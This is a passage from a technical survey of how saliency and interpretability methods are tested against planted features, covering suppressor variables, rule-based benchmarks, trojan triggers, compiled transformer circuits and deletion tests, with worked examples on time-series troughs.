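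But the cue made very little difference to accuracy. With frontal views, ConvNeXt-Small reached 99.89 per cent on matching backgrounds after correlated training and 99.88 per cent after uncorrelated training. On random backgrounds the figures were 99.80 and 99.83. The signs alone are nearly enough to identify the class, so a faithful method should show only a small shift in the maps, and the shift was mostly small. A stronger test would need signs that are harder to read, so that using the background would improve the networks' accuracy more.

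The level of the scores is harder to explain than the shift. Even after training with random backgrounds, Kernel SHAP put between a quarter and just over a third of the importance outside the sign. This may be because the sign's outline is visible only against its surroundings. When Sielemann and colleagues trained networks on signs of a single shape, so that the outline no longer helped, the share of importance on the sign rose by 0.03 to 0.08. But those networks also had only 25 classes to distinguish instead of 82, so the outline may not fully explain the scores.

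The shoulders of a trough play the same role as the background of a sign. The network needs something outside the mask to compare the trough with.

### An input that helps without carrying the class

A flat stretch of a recording can help a network measure a trough, as the first section mentioned. The smallest version of this needs only two inputs. Let every recording shift up or down as a whole by a random amount d, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and unrelated to the class. Measured from their average levels, the bottom of the trough and the shoulder then have the values

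x₁ = y + d

x₂ = d

where y is −1 for the class with deep troughs and +1 for the class with shallow ones.

The sign of x₁ gives the right class 84 per cent of the time, since it fails only when d is larger than 1 in the wrong direction. The shoulder alone does no better than guessing, at 50 per cent. Together they give 100 per cent, because x₁ − x₂ = y. A network that computes this difference has the gradient (1, −1), so half of its gradient map falls on the shoulder, even though the shoulder is statistically independent of the class.

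The shoulder's share of the gradient can exceed half. Suppose the shoulder picks up only a quarter of the shift, so that x₂ = d/4. The perfect network is then x₁ − 4x₂, and 80 per cent of the gradient falls on the shoulder. The weaker the trace of the shift in the suppressor, the more the network has to amplify it.

The shoulder is unpredictive, but a network that lost it would drop from 100 to 84 per cent accuracy. This undermines the argument in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* that importance on an unpredictive background must be an error.

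The example goes back to a 2014 paper by Haufe and colleagues on how to read the weights of linear models of brain recordings. They proposed replacing each weight with the covariance between that input and the model's output. They call the result the activation pattern, which is unrelated to the class activation map. The network x₁ − x₂ outputs y, which has a covariance of 1 with the bottom of the trough and 0 with the shoulder. The activation pattern is therefore (1, 0), which leaves out the shoulder.

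### Benchmarks with suppressors

Wilming, Budding and colleagues, in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, extended the example to 8-by-8-pixel images. The class affected a blob in the upper left corner and another in the lower left. A random distractor, unrelated to the class, affected the upper left and upper right corners. The upper right corner by itself therefore gave no information about the class, but a classifier could use it to remove the distractor's effect from the upper left.

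They made 100 datasets of 1,000 pictures at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers on them. At the highest strength the classifiers were almost perfect. The maps were then scored by AUC-ROC against the pixels that the class affected, where chance is 0.5:

- LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one input, levelled off at about 0.6. So did two methods that shuffle the values of one input and measure the damage.
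- SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation did moderately well.
- The activation pattern came close to 1, as did PatternNet, which applies the same idea layer by layer.

The shuffling methods and layer-wise relevance propagation gave more importance to the upper right corner, which contained only the distractor, than to the lower left, which contained a clean copy of the class signal. Wilming and colleagues suggest that these methods mainly show how the classifier extracts the signal rather than where the signal is.

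However, the activation pattern had an advantage. The mask consisted of the pixels that vary with the class, and for an accurate classifier the activation pattern estimates exactly those pixels, so its win is unsurprising.

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, moved on to problems that a linear classifier mostly can't solve. Their 64 by 64 pixel pictures contain T-shaped or L-shaped patterns of four blocks, called tetrominoes. In the linear task, one class has a T near the upper left corner and the other has an L near the lower right. In the second task, the pattern multiplies the background instead of adding to it, and in the third, the pattern moves and rotates. In the fourth, every picture has both patterns, and the class depends on whether they have the same sign.

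The backgrounds are white noise, smoothed noise or photographs. Neighbouring pixels are unrelated in white noise, but smoothing makes them similar, so a pixel just outside the T indicates how much noise lies under the T. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026), which uses the same pictures, attributes the suppression effect to this.

The accuracies suggest that the classifiers did use the surroundings to subtract the noise. In the linear task, a linear classifier reached 89.7 per cent on white noise and 100.0 per cent on smoothed noise, although the pattern was fainter in the smoothed noise (a weight of 0.02 in the mixture instead of 0.03). Subtracting the noise would explain this improvement.

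*XAI-TRIS* compared 16 saliency methods on up to three kinds of network. For most methods, the maps matched the tetrominoes less well with smoothed backgrounds than with white noise. The drop in relevance mass accuracy was clearest for the moving patterns. No method was best throughout. In the moving-pattern and same-sign tasks with smoothed backgrounds, the Laplace filter, which doesn't use the network, beat nearly every method.

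That last result is less serious than it sounds. The Laplace filter subtracts neighbouring pixels from each pixel, so it removes smooth noise, much as a good classifier would, and leaves the edges of the tetromino. The moving patterns also had to be very conspicuous for all the networks to learn the task, and *XAI-TRIS* advises some caution about those results for that reason.

Whitening, which transforms the inputs so that they are uncorrelated and equally variable, looks like a way out. For the bottom and the shoulder, the symmetric version of the transformation gives

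z₁ = (2y + d)/√5

z₂ = (−y + 2d)/√5

After whitening, the perfect network becomes (2z₁ − z₂)/√5, with two thirds of its gradient on the first input and one third on the second. Whitening mixes some of the trough into the second input, which therefore contains some of y and is no longer a suppressor, but is also no longer just the shoulder. In this example, whitening makes the map match the statistics by changing the inputs themselves.

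### Should the map show the suppressor?

Wilming and colleagues hold that a feature should count as important only if it has a statistical link with the class. In their notation, the set of features that a method may highlight is

F = { i : xᵢ is not independent of y }

Their reason is that people read maps this way, whatever the formulas mean. They give the example of a disease that is equally common in men and women but has a physiological marker whose normal level differs between them. A model can diagnose more accurately by subtracting the normal level for each sex. A doctor who sees that sex has a high importance may wrongly conclude that it is linked to the disease, or may know that it isn't and distrust a model that is working properly.

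They also object to the usual tests of faithfulness. The bottom and the shoulder move together in real recordings, so changing one while holding the other fixed creates signals that never occur. *XAI-TRIS* goes further and questions whether tests of faithfulness can replace tests against a known link with the class.

On the other hand, Jacovi and Goldberg use a definition of faithfulness based on the model's actual reasoning, which includes subtracting the shoulder. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* describes a measure in line with this definition, called faithfulness correlation, whose formula does not include the class. It replaces sets of inputs with reference values and correlates the change in output with the total score of the replaced inputs.

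Faithfulness correlation and agreement with a mask of the planted location can rank the same two maps in opposite order. Suppose y = −1 and d = 2, so the bottom is 1 and the shoulder is 2, and add a third input that the network ignores. Replacing each input in turn with zero lowers the output by 1, −2 and 0. The gradient × input map has these same scores, so its faithfulness correlation is 1. A map with all its importance on the bottom, (1, 0, 0), gets 0.76. But that map matches a mask on the bottom perfectly, while the gradient × input map gives the shoulder the largest score by magnitude.

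Showing the shoulder in the map is useful in practice. If the sensor fails during the shoulder and records its average value, the network's accuracy falls from 100 to 84 per cent, and whoever maintains the system should know that. In the medical example, a patient whose sex was entered wrongly would get a less reliable diagnosis. Wilming and colleagues accept that knowing what influences a model can be useful for debugging, but they object to treating that influence as information about the disease.

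The definition by statistical link also has a problem, as the same-sign task in *XAI-TRIS* shows. In each class, the T is brighter than the background in half of the pictures and darker in the other half, and the same is true of the L, so no single pixel is linked to the class. Taken literally, the definition makes F empty, even though the networks can only solve the task by using both tetrominoes. *XAI-TRIS* describes its mask for this task as equivalent to the 2022 definition, but the mask is justified here only because the paper also allows features that are linked to the class "by construction". Wilming and colleagues foresaw that the distinction might become unclear when the information lies in relations between features.

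Like the shoulder, a pixel of the T is independent of the class by itself but informative when combined with another input. Most people would probably want a map to show the T and would be less sure about the shoulder, but a test on single inputs can't justify treating them differently.

The activation pattern also fails when cues are redundant. In the earlier example, the trough and the offset both equal the class, so each has a covariance of 1 with the output of every perfect network, including the one that uses only the offset. For that network, the gradient correctly gives the trough a score of zero, but the activation pattern highlights it in full. Removing suppressors this way therefore brings back features the network doesn't use. Wilming and colleagues noticed a related problem in PatternNet, whose maps of single pictures closely matched its average map and barely resembled the pictures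 themselves.

As a compromise, they propose highlighting only inputs that both influence the model and are linked to the class. This highlights only the offset in the first example and only the bottom of the trough in the second. It would highlight nothing in the same-sign task.

Requiring highlighted inputs to be linked with the class seems to be the wrong standard for someone asking what the network uses, since a map limited to those inputs would leave out part of how the network works. The requirement makes more sense for someone who wants to learn about a disease from the map. Scoring a map on the trough alone implicitly adopts this second goal. A slightly wider mask won't fix this if the suppressor is a flat stretch fifty steps away.

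Two kinds of test data would show whether a shoulder is a suppressor. The first contains only the shoulders. A network trained on suppressing shoulders alone should do no better than guessing. In the equivalent test on photographs, in *Noise or Signal*, networks trained only on backgrounds reached about 40 to 50 per cent accuracy, against 11 per cent for guessing, so those backgrounds were real cues.

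The second consists of the original recordings, each shifted as a whole by, say, 1. The shift doesn't change the output of a network that measures the trough against the shoulder, but it changes the output of one that reads only the bottom by 1. These recordings also avoid the objection about impossible signals, because whole recordings shift in the training data too. In this example, any network with accuracy above 84 per cent must be using more than the bottom of the trough.

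### Features without a location

Some features, such as a rising trend, a typical frequency or a number of repetitions, belong to the signal as a whole. They can separate two classes perfectly, but the experimenter can't point to a stretch of the signal where they were planted. A mask over the whole signal doesn't help, because every map would then have perfect precision. The tint in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* is the same kind of feature, because it covers every pixel. The number of motifs in two of the *ShapeX* datasets is also such a feature, in a way, because the masks mark the motifs but no single motif decides the class.

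According to Kechris and colleagues, Schröder and colleagues showed in 2023 that saliency over time steps can fail when the labels of a time series depend on hidden structure such as frequency. The 2023 experiments used synthetic signals.

Kechris and colleagues built their classifier of slow and fast waves by hand, so we know what the network does. Each signal is a single cosine wave, and the two filters split the frequencies at 2.5 Hz, which lies between the two classes. ReLU and averaging then measure the height of the wave in each filter's output, so the filter that lets the wave through determines the class.

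A short calculation shows why integrated gradients over time marked this wave at regular intervals. This network has no biases, so with a reference of zeros, integrated gradients equal gradient × input. The gradient depends on where the filter's output is positive, which for a slow wave is around the crests. With ideal filters, the score at a time step where the wave has the value c is proportional to

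c · (0.5 + 0.64c)

This is 1.14 at a crest, where c = 1, and 0.14 at a trough, where c = −1, so the crests of a slow wave score about eight times as high as the troughs. For a fast wave, the other filter removes the constant 0.5, and every trough scores the same as every crest.

A map of the fast class marks each trough in the wave, so someone looking for troughs would find them. The scores are correct as integrated gradients defines them, and they add up to the output. But the network would respond just as strongly if the wave shifted in time so that a crest fell where a trough had been.

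To get a more readable map, Kechris and colleagues treat the network as a function of the signal's frequency components. A transform T turns the signal x into components z, and its inverse turns them back, so S(T⁻¹(z)) is the same output as before. They then apply integrated gradients to the components:

aᵢ = 2 ∫₀¹ Re[ (zᵢ − z′ᵢ) · ∂S(T⁻¹(z))/∂zᵢ ] du

The derivative is taken along the straight path from the reference z′ to z. The components are complex numbers that record the height and position of each wave. Re keeps the real part of the product. The scores still add up to the difference in output between the signal and the reference. This calculation produced the single peaks at 1 Hz and 4 Hz.

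Those peaks are much easier to read than the map over time, but they are weaker evidence for the method than they first appear. A pure wave has only one nonzero frequency component, just as a trough in an otherwise empty signal is the only nonzero part over time. With a reference of zeros, every other component must get a score of zero, so the whole output is assigned to that one. Even a network that detected crests one by one would get a frequency map with a peak in the same place.

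Kechris and colleagues prove that, for a network with one filter, the height of the peak reflects how strongly the filter passes the frequency at the peak. A harder test would add a second wave of equal height to every signal, at a frequency unrelated to the class. A useful frequency map should leave that wave out or give it much less importance.

Mapping importance over frequency instead of time could settle some questions about troughs. The averager uses only a signal's mean, which is the component at frequency zero, so its frequency map would show all the importance there. A dip filter whose weights add up to zero doesn't respond to the mean, so its map would show no importance at frequency zero, even though the time maps of both networks may highlight the trough. But a trough of ten steps in a signal of 100 spreads over roughly the ten lowest frequencies, so the frequency map of a real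 trough detector would be broad and hard to read, much like the time map of the frequency classifier.

Kechris and colleagues therefore regard the choice of axis as part of the task. They use frequency for estimating heart rate from a wearable sensor, separate sources for detecting seizures in brain recordings, and a split into trend and seasonal pattern for a forecasting network. This is sensible when the user has a good idea of what might matter, but the user's expectation then shapes the map before the network is examined, and a trough would be easy to overlook if the user chose the wrong domain.

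One can test the network on signals in which each frequency component keeps its amplitude but is shifted in time by a random amount. This preserves the signal's mean and frequency content but spreads the trough over the whole recording as an irregular ripple. The output of a network that averages the signal stays the same, and the output of one that relies on the strength of certain frequencies should change little, but a trough detector should mostly stop responding. Testing whether a network uses a trend requires different signals, in which deep and shallow troughs each appear equally often on rising and falling recordings. If the output follows the slope and ignores the depth, that network did not use the highlighted trough to separate the classes.

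## Networks whose reasoning is fixed in advance

Planting features in the training data limits what a network can use, but the network may learn to use only some of them. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) planted informative objects at the centre and at the edge of their training images. One network classified every training image correctly using only the objects at the edge.

Researchers can control what the network uses in several ways. In general, the more firmly a method fixes the reasoning, the less the network resembles one trained normally.

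### Data that only one rule fits

In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) trained networks on every combination of a few objects, so that most wrong rules would fail on at least one combination. Their benchmark, SMERF, uses black images of 64 by 64 pixels. Each image can contain a letter (A or B), a large white box and a small white box, all in random positions. Because any of these can be absent, there are 12 combinations, and a rule assigns a class to each.

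In one of the two simple rules, the class depends only on whether the large box is present, and in the other it depends only on the letter. Five complex rules involve several objects. One requires both boxes, and the other four are conditional. For example, if the large box is present, the small box decides the class, and otherwise the letter does.

Kim and colleagues tested each network on new images of every combination. Accuracy was 100 per cent on every combination for the simple rules and between 90 and 100 per cent for the complex rules. They then compared ten saliency methods, some in several versions, by the share of importance each assigned to the relevant objects, and counted a share above half as a success.

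With the simple rules, most methods succeeded on average, but the plain gradient and guided backpropagation did not. Adding irrelevant objects to an image shifted importance away from the relevant one, even though the rule stayed the same. With the complex rules, only one version of layer-wise relevance propagation succeeded on every combination, and only for the rule that required both boxes. In the paper's examples, integrated gradients highlighted nearly every object under all seven rules, so a reader couldn't tell from those maps which rule a network followed.

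The networks for the complex rules were also larger, but the scores fell in the same way when Kim and colleagues repeated the tests with two standard architectures. The worst scores fell further when the backgrounds were photographs of baseball stadiums.

Some of the low scores may come from the answer key. With the conditional rule above, 13 of 15 versions scored lowest on images with the large box and the letter B but no small box. The answer key marks only the large box in these images. Most methods favoured the letter, which is a real error. But the class depends just as much on the absence of the small box, and an absence gives a method no object to highlight.

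The accuracy checks rule out a network that lets an irrelevant object decide the class, but they don't fully determine how a network applies the rule. Under the letter rule, every image contains an A or a B, so a network could detect only the A and choose the other class whenever it finds none. This network would be perfectly accurate, but according to the key, its map should highlight the B, which it never detects.

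The earlier network that took 60 per cent of its output from the trough and 40 per cent from the offset would also pass. Training on every combination of trough and offset removes the benefit of using the offset, which makes such a network less likely but doesn't rule it out. The advantage of this approach is that the networks are otherwise ordinary, since gradient descent chose all their weights.

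Schwenke and Atzmueller (2024), in *Saliency Methods are Encoders*, go further and generate every possible combination of input values. Their smallest dataset has eight inputs, each −1 or 1, so there are only 256 combinations. Two inputs feed an AND gate, two an OR gate and two an exclusive OR gate, while the last two are unused. A final gate combines the three results into the class. If both inputs of the OR gate are true, either is enough to make its output true, so there are several correct explanations, but they can list them all.

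The study focused on 233 networks that classified every held-out input correctly. All 12 saliency methods sometimes ranked an idle input above one that the answer required. This is good evidence that the rankings don't reliably show which inputs the rule needs. However, the idle inputs could have changed a network's score without changing the class, and a faithful map would have to show that effect.

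### Planted triggers

A trojan is a hidden response that someone trains into a network. Whenever a trigger appears in the input, such as a small patch in an image, the network outputs a class the attacker chose. Researchers can add the trigger to new images to test whether the network responds to it, and add a different patch of the same size to test whether any unfamiliar patch has the same effect.

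In 2023, Casper and colleagues tested 16 saliency methods on trojaned image networks. They measured the average absolute difference between each map and a mask of the trigger, and included an edge detector and a blank map for comparison. Most methods beat the edge detector most of the time, but all except occlusion nearly always did worse than the blank map.

A map can rank every step correctly and still do worse on this measure than a blank map. Suppose the trigger is a ten-step trough in a signal of 100 steps, and a map gives each trough step 0.5 and every other step 0.1. All the trough steps rank above the others, so the map's AUC-PR is 1. But its average difference from the mask is 0.14, while a blank map's is 0.10. A map that gives one trough step a 1 and leaves everything else blank does better than both, with a difference of 0.09. The poor results may therefore mean only that most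 maps spread some importance over the rest of the image.

If adding the trigger reliably changes the output and adding other patches doesn't, the output depends on the trigger. This test doesn't show whether the network needs the whole patch or ignores everything around it, so both remain assumptions. The method works on full-sized networks because only some of the training data are unusual. But a trigger is meant to override all other evidence, which probably makes it easier to find than a trough whose depth the network computes relative to its shoulders.

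### Networks trained to follow a program

Unlike the previous two approaches, Tracr fixes the steps between input and output. Introduced by Lindner and colleagues in 2023, it compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. One such program computes what fraction of the symbols so far were an x. A block of units in the first layer marks each x, and an attention head, which combines information from different positions, averages the marks. The parts that carry out the computation are called the circuit.

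Compiled networks look very different from trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most of a compiled network's weights and activations are zero, so a method might do well on compiled networks and fail elsewhere. InterpBench therefore trains more ordinary-looking networks to follow the same programs.

The training repeatedly runs both networks on one text but replaces their marks for x with those from a second text. The compiled network then reports the second text's fraction, and the other network learns to do the same. An earlier form of this training did not constrain the parts outside the circuit, and some of them came to affect the output. Gupta and colleagues added a penalty for any change in the output when the values in those parts are swapped.

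The collection has 86 networks. Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 main ones until those networks passed all swaps on the validation data, inside and outside the circuit. In the example they plot, the weights have nearly the same distribution as those of a normally trained network.

The guarantee applies to inputs like those in training, and to parts no smaller than an attention head or a layer's block of units, so what happens inside such a part is still unknown. When Gupta and colleagues set parts outside the circuit to zero instead of swapping them, the output changed. They accept that the circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable. The networks are also very small, and each performs only one task.

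### Tests of internal explanations

Known circuits are useful for testing mechanistic interpretability methods. These methods try to identify which internal parts of a network matter, how they connect and what they compute, so they can't be scored with a mask over time steps.

Gupta and colleagues tested five methods that search for circuits. ACDC, which removes connections and checks the effect on the output, did significantly better than all the others except one that scores connections with integrated gradients. A version of that method that uses plain gradients did poorly, possibly because training had made the gradients very small. That would resemble the way the plain gradient missed the saturated troughs.

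For ordinary language models, there is usually no known circuit to compare with. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) compares methods for locating circuits on four tasks and five models, and finds that those based on attribution or on optimising a mask work best. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition on the *MIB* benchmark, in which combining several methods and filtering out parts with unstable effects improved results. The competition scored circuits by faithfulness, meaning how well the output is preserved when everything outside the circuit is replaced. This is close to sufficiency for saliency maps.

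In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the better of two circuits gets the better score. They took ten circuits from InterpBench and four that people had identified in language models, and made many altered versions of each without changing its size. They then compared pairs of altered circuits, counting as better the one that more often matched the intact network's answers on new inputs.

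When activations from other inputs replaced those outside the circuit, faithfulness scores ranked the worse circuit higher in 0.7 to 16.3 per cent of pairs, depending on the task. When zeros replaced them, the rate was about 70 per cent on two InterpBench tasks. Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to the replacements, which put the remaining parts into conditions that never occur in the intact network. Restoring some of the original signals reversed 96 of 100 selected errors.

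Like faithfulness, their measure of quality replaces everything outside the circuit rather than comparing the circuit directly with the known one. But it considers only the answers, while faithfulness compares whole probability distributions, so some disagreement would be normal. The rates with zeros seem too high for that difference alone to explain.

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, gave the circuits to language-model agents and asked what each part does. The benchmark has 84 circuits with 163 parts, and each part has one of five roles. The agents named the right role for 67 to 79 per cent of the parts, depending on the model. Always choosing the most common role would be right for 44 per cent. The agents' written descriptions scored only 0.25 to 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, so they often chose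 the right label without fully understanding the part. A saliency map can't make this kind of mistake, because it doesn't describe what the network does with a value.

Other tests plant features directly in artificial activations. A sparse autoencoder learns a list of directions and describes each activation pattern as a sum of a few of them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) built patterns from 3,200 known directions. Three of the four autoencoder types explained 67 to 73 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions, while the fourth recovered nearly all of them in one setting. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports 200 fits to a known list of features. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but none of the fits fully recovered the list. An autoencoder can reproduce the data without finding the planted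 directions, much as a classifier can be accurate without using the planted trough.

Even a known computation can have more than one correct description. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) describes a network that detects an A followed by a B. If one internal coordinate represents "AB detected", that coordinate alone explains the output. If there are only separate coordinates for the A and the B, the explanation has to involve their product. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still treats it as an open question whether explanations of mechanisms have an objective ground truth.

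### Weights set by hand

Choosing every weight gives the strongest guarantee of which features a network uses. The frequency classifier of Kechris and colleagues was built this way, and AttributionLab contains larger networks of this kind for images. Its main network identifies the most common colour among several patches. The first layers detect certain exact colours, and later layers count the pixels. Although one of these networks has 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters, its designers know that every patch pixel counts equally.

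Zhang, Li and colleagues used this network to test saliency methods. DeepSHAP, which combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values, found the right pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. Integrated gradients failed with a black reference and passed with the exact background colour, although that colour was almost black. This pass is weak evidence for the method, because background pixels that equal the reference always score zero and all the other pixels belong to the mask. With this reference, integrated gradients would put all the importance inside the mask for any network, unless every score were zero.

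They also built a version that responds erratically to unfamiliar colours, as a trained network might. The erratic responses made the insertion test, a common test of saliency maps, nearly useless. This test adds pixels in the order of importance given by the map and tracks the network's output. Its ranking of the saliency methods had a correlation of 0.02 with the true ranking, compared with 0.42 when the network had no erratic responses.

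Zhang, Li and colleagues use their networks only to reject methods. A single failure disproves the claim that a method works on every network of that type, but passing doesn't show that the method works on trained networks. They acknowledge that their networks don't fully resemble trained ones, and they tested only images.

### A trough detector

A hand-set trough detector can be very simple. It needs a matched filter, which is a filter whose weights have the shape of the pattern it looks for. For a ten-step trough with a five-step shoulder on each side, the weights are +0.1 on the shoulders and −0.1 on the trough. At each position t, the filter gives

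c(t) = average of the shoulder values − average of the trough values

The network subtracts a threshold of 2, sets negative results to zero, and keeps the largest:

S(x) = maximum over t of ReLU(c(t) − 2)

It outputs class B if S is above zero. On the 100-step signals with a trough of −3 and a noise level of 1, it is right more than 99 per cent of the time if both shoulders fit inside the signal. The averager is right 93 per cent of the time. Raising the whole signal, which caused errors in the averager, makes no difference here.

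Without noise, c is 3 at the trough and S is 1. The table gives the score at each time step for this signal and the same signal raised by 5.

| Map | Each trough step | Each shoulder step | Each trough step, signal raised | Each shoulder step, signal raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Gradient × input | 0.30 | 0 | −0.20 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients from zeros | 0.10 | 0 | −0.07 | 0.17 |
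| Integrated gradients from a flat line at shoulder level | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

All four maps correctly give the other 80 steps a score of zero. But raising the signal changes two of the maps, although the network's output and its sensitivity to each step remain the same. A faithful map of this detector should stay the same when the signal is raised, move with the trough, and be blank when the detector finds nothing. A map that ranks steps by their distance from the mean would highlight something even in pure noise.

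The gradient and the last map in the table differ mainly at the shoulders. Lowering both shoulders by 1 would switch the detector off, so a full account of this network has to include them. The last map omits them because they equal its reference, so a reader could easily conclude that only the low values matter.

Because the weights are known, the mask can be derived from them instead of from the planted trough. The gradient has a relevance mass accuracy of 1 with the resulting 20-step mask, but would score 0.5 with a mask on the 10 planted steps.

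Even when every weight is known, saliency methods can produce different maps, each correct under its own definition of importance. Suppose a signal has two troughs far apart, with depths of 3 and 2.9. The network keeps only the largest result, so the gradient marks only the deeper trough. Flattening that whole trough lowers the output only from 1 to 0.9, because the network then uses the other one, so occlusion would give the deeper trough a score of 0.1. Shapley values would give the deeper trough 0.55 and the other 0.45.

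A trained network would probably divide the work among many filters, and might respond to the slopes as well. InterpBench's approach could make the detector more like a trained network. One could train Wang and colleagues' architecture on pairs of signals, swapping the activations of a few chosen filters between them. Training would require the output to follow the depth of the trough in the signal that supplied those activations, and to stay the same when the activations of any other filters in that layer were swapped. Gradient descent would choose the weights, and the experimenter would know which filters carry the depth, but not how the earlier layers measure it.

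## Testing reliance by changing the trough

The weights of a hand-built detector show what it uses, but for a trained network the most direct evidence comes from changing the trough and seeing how the output changes. This test doesn't involve a saliency map, so we can use its result to judge one.

### Five edits and a control

Take the 100-step signals with a trough of −3 at steps 41 to 50, and let S be the network's raw score for class B. The raw score is better than the probability here, because a probability already close to 1 can't rise. Five edits change different properties of the trough:

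- **Filling** replaces the ten low steps with ordinary background.
- **Deepening** lowers the eight inner steps by another 2. The two outer steps stay at −3, so the steepest change between neighbouring steps is still 3.
- **Moving** puts the trough at steps 71 to 80 and fills the gap with background.
- **Smoothing** replaces each sudden drop with a four-step ramp centred on the old edge. The depth and the sum of the values stay the same, but the steepest change falls from 3 to 0.6.
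- **Transplanting** copies the trough, with five steps of shoulder on each side, into a class A signal.

The control raises ten background steps by 3 and leaves the trough unchanged. Filling the trough also raises ten steps by 3, so the two edits are the same size.

The table shows what should happen to S. "Position" means low values at the trough's usual time steps, which a network can use only if the trough always lies in the same place. "Flanks" means the steepest change in the signal.

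| Edit | Network uses depth | Flanks | Position | Average level | Something outside the trough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls | Stays |
| Deepening | Rises | Stays | Stays or rises | Rises | Stays |
| Moving | Stays | Stays | Falls | Stays | Stays |
| Smoothing | Stays or falls a little | Falls | Stays or falls a little | Stays | Stays |
| Transplanting into class A | Rises | Rises | Rises only at the usual place | Rises | Stays |
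| Control: raising ten steps elsewhere | Stays | Stays | Stays | Falls | Stays, unless the edit hits it |

The control is needed because filling the trough can change a network's answer even if the network doesn't detect troughs. Filling it moves the signal's mean from −0.3 to 0, and the averager changes its answer from B to A. The control also moves the mean to 0, and the averager's answer changes in the same way. The hand-set trough detector, by contrast, keeps its score of 1 under the control.

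Using only one edit can also mislead. Smoothing lowers that detector's score from 1 to 0.28 because the four-step ramps extend into the shoulders, and this drop could be mistaken for evidence that the detector responds to steep flanks. Deepening the trough raises the score to 2.6, which wouldn't happen if the detector responded only to the steepest change.

To find out whether the trough separates the classes, one has to edit both classes. In the five-step example, zeroing the bottom of the shared trough flipped class B, yet the difference between the two outputs stayed the same. A useful measure is therefore how much of the gap between the classes disappears:

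share = 1 − (gap after filling every trough) / (gap before)

Changing the shared trough removes a share of 0 from the gap. For the network S = αu + (1 − α)v, which combined the trough with an accidental offset, the gap shrinks from 2 to 2(1 − α), so the share removed is α.

Some networks don't add up their cues, so an experimenter needs to transplant troughs as well as fill them. If either the trough or the offset is enough for class B, filling the trough changes nothing because the offset remains, but transplanting the trough into a class A signal produces the full class B score. An experimenter who only filled troughs would miss this reliance. If the network requires both cues, filling the trough removes the class B score, and transplanting the trough into a class A signal has no effect.

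### Keeping the edited signals realistic

If an edited signal looks like nothing in the training data, the output may change because the signal is unfamiliar, not because the trough is gone. Filling the trough with zeros can cause this problem. In noise with a standard deviation of 1, the chance that ten given steps all lie within 0.1 of zero is about one in a hundred billion. The training data contain no such flat stretch, so the network's response to one could be almost anything. Filling the trough with fresh noise avoids this.

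A planted trough allows a better edit. The generating program added the trough to a background, so subtracting the trough gives exactly the signal the program would have produced without it. If the experimenter rescaled each signal before training, the subtraction has to come before the rescaling.

With real recordings, one can replace the trough with a stretch from a recording of the other class, shifted so that the levels match at both ends. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) regenerates the input after editing it and uses random deletions of the same number of parts as a control.

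Deepening or smoothing a trough is riskier than filling it. If every training trough was 3 deep with sudden drops, one that is 5 deep or has ramps is new to the network. Training on a range of depths and slopes helps, as does keeping the edits within that range. Another check is to measure how unusual the edited signals are to the network. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) did this for images in *Back to the Baseline*, comparing the network's internal activations for an edited picture with those for the nearest example. They found a trade-off between the usual replacements, which either left much of the information in place or produced unusual pictures.

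### The deletion test

The edits above require someone to know about the trough. The deletion test automates them by replacing the steps a saliency map ranks highest, so it also works when nobody knows the feature. It replaces these steps one after another and records the network's probability for the class after each replacement.

There are two orders. Most relevant first (MoRF) starts with the highest-scoring steps, and least relevant first (LeRF) starts with the lowest-scoring ones. If the map is faithful, the probability should fall quickly in the first order and slowly in the second. The degradation score is the average difference between the two curves over m replacements:

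DS = (1/m) Σᵢ (LeRFᵢ − MoRFᵢ)

Here LeRFᵢ and MoRFᵢ are the probabilities after i replacements. The score lies between −1 and 1, and a map that ranks the steps at random should get about 0.

The degradation score depends on the network as well as the map. Suppose a perfect map ranks the ten trough steps first, and the network gives class B a probability of 1 as long as at least k of them are intact and gives class A a probability of 1 otherwise. Over ten replacements, the score is k/10. It is 1 if class B requires all ten steps and 0.1 if it requires only one, although the map is equally good in both cases. The score can therefore be used to compare maps of the same network on the same signals, but a difference in score between two networks or two classes may not reflect the quality of the maps.

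Random and reversed rankings of a signal's stretches are useful comparisons, and *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) includes both. It also varies the replacement, because its classifier describes each stretch by weights that add up to 1. Equal weights or the average training weights keep that sum, but setting every weight to zero does not.

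Results can vary a lot between signals. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) ran the test on 30 sales series picked at random from 174,685. The forecasts got worse much faster when the important positions were deleted first than when positions were deleted in random order. But the standard deviation of this effect was about as large as its mean, so the average is a poor predictor of the effect on any one series.

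The result can also depend on whether the test deletes single time steps or connected stretches. Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Get Me Wrong*, used both versions on time series and warn that each favours maps that match its way of deleting. Deleting connected stretches suits a smooth map with one broad peak. But a trough has two flanks, and one stretch centred on the highest score may remove only one of them.

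Even for a linear network, the replacement value determines which saliency method scores best. Picard and colleagues prove that gradient × input, integrated gradients and occlusion are optimal when the replacement is zero, while the plain gradient is optimal when the test adds random noise between 0 and 1. In each case, the optimal method is the one whose formula resembles the effect of the edit. Setting xᵢ to zero changes the output by its weight times xᵢ, while adding noise changes it by half the weight on average, whatever xᵢ is.

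### Retraining on damaged signals

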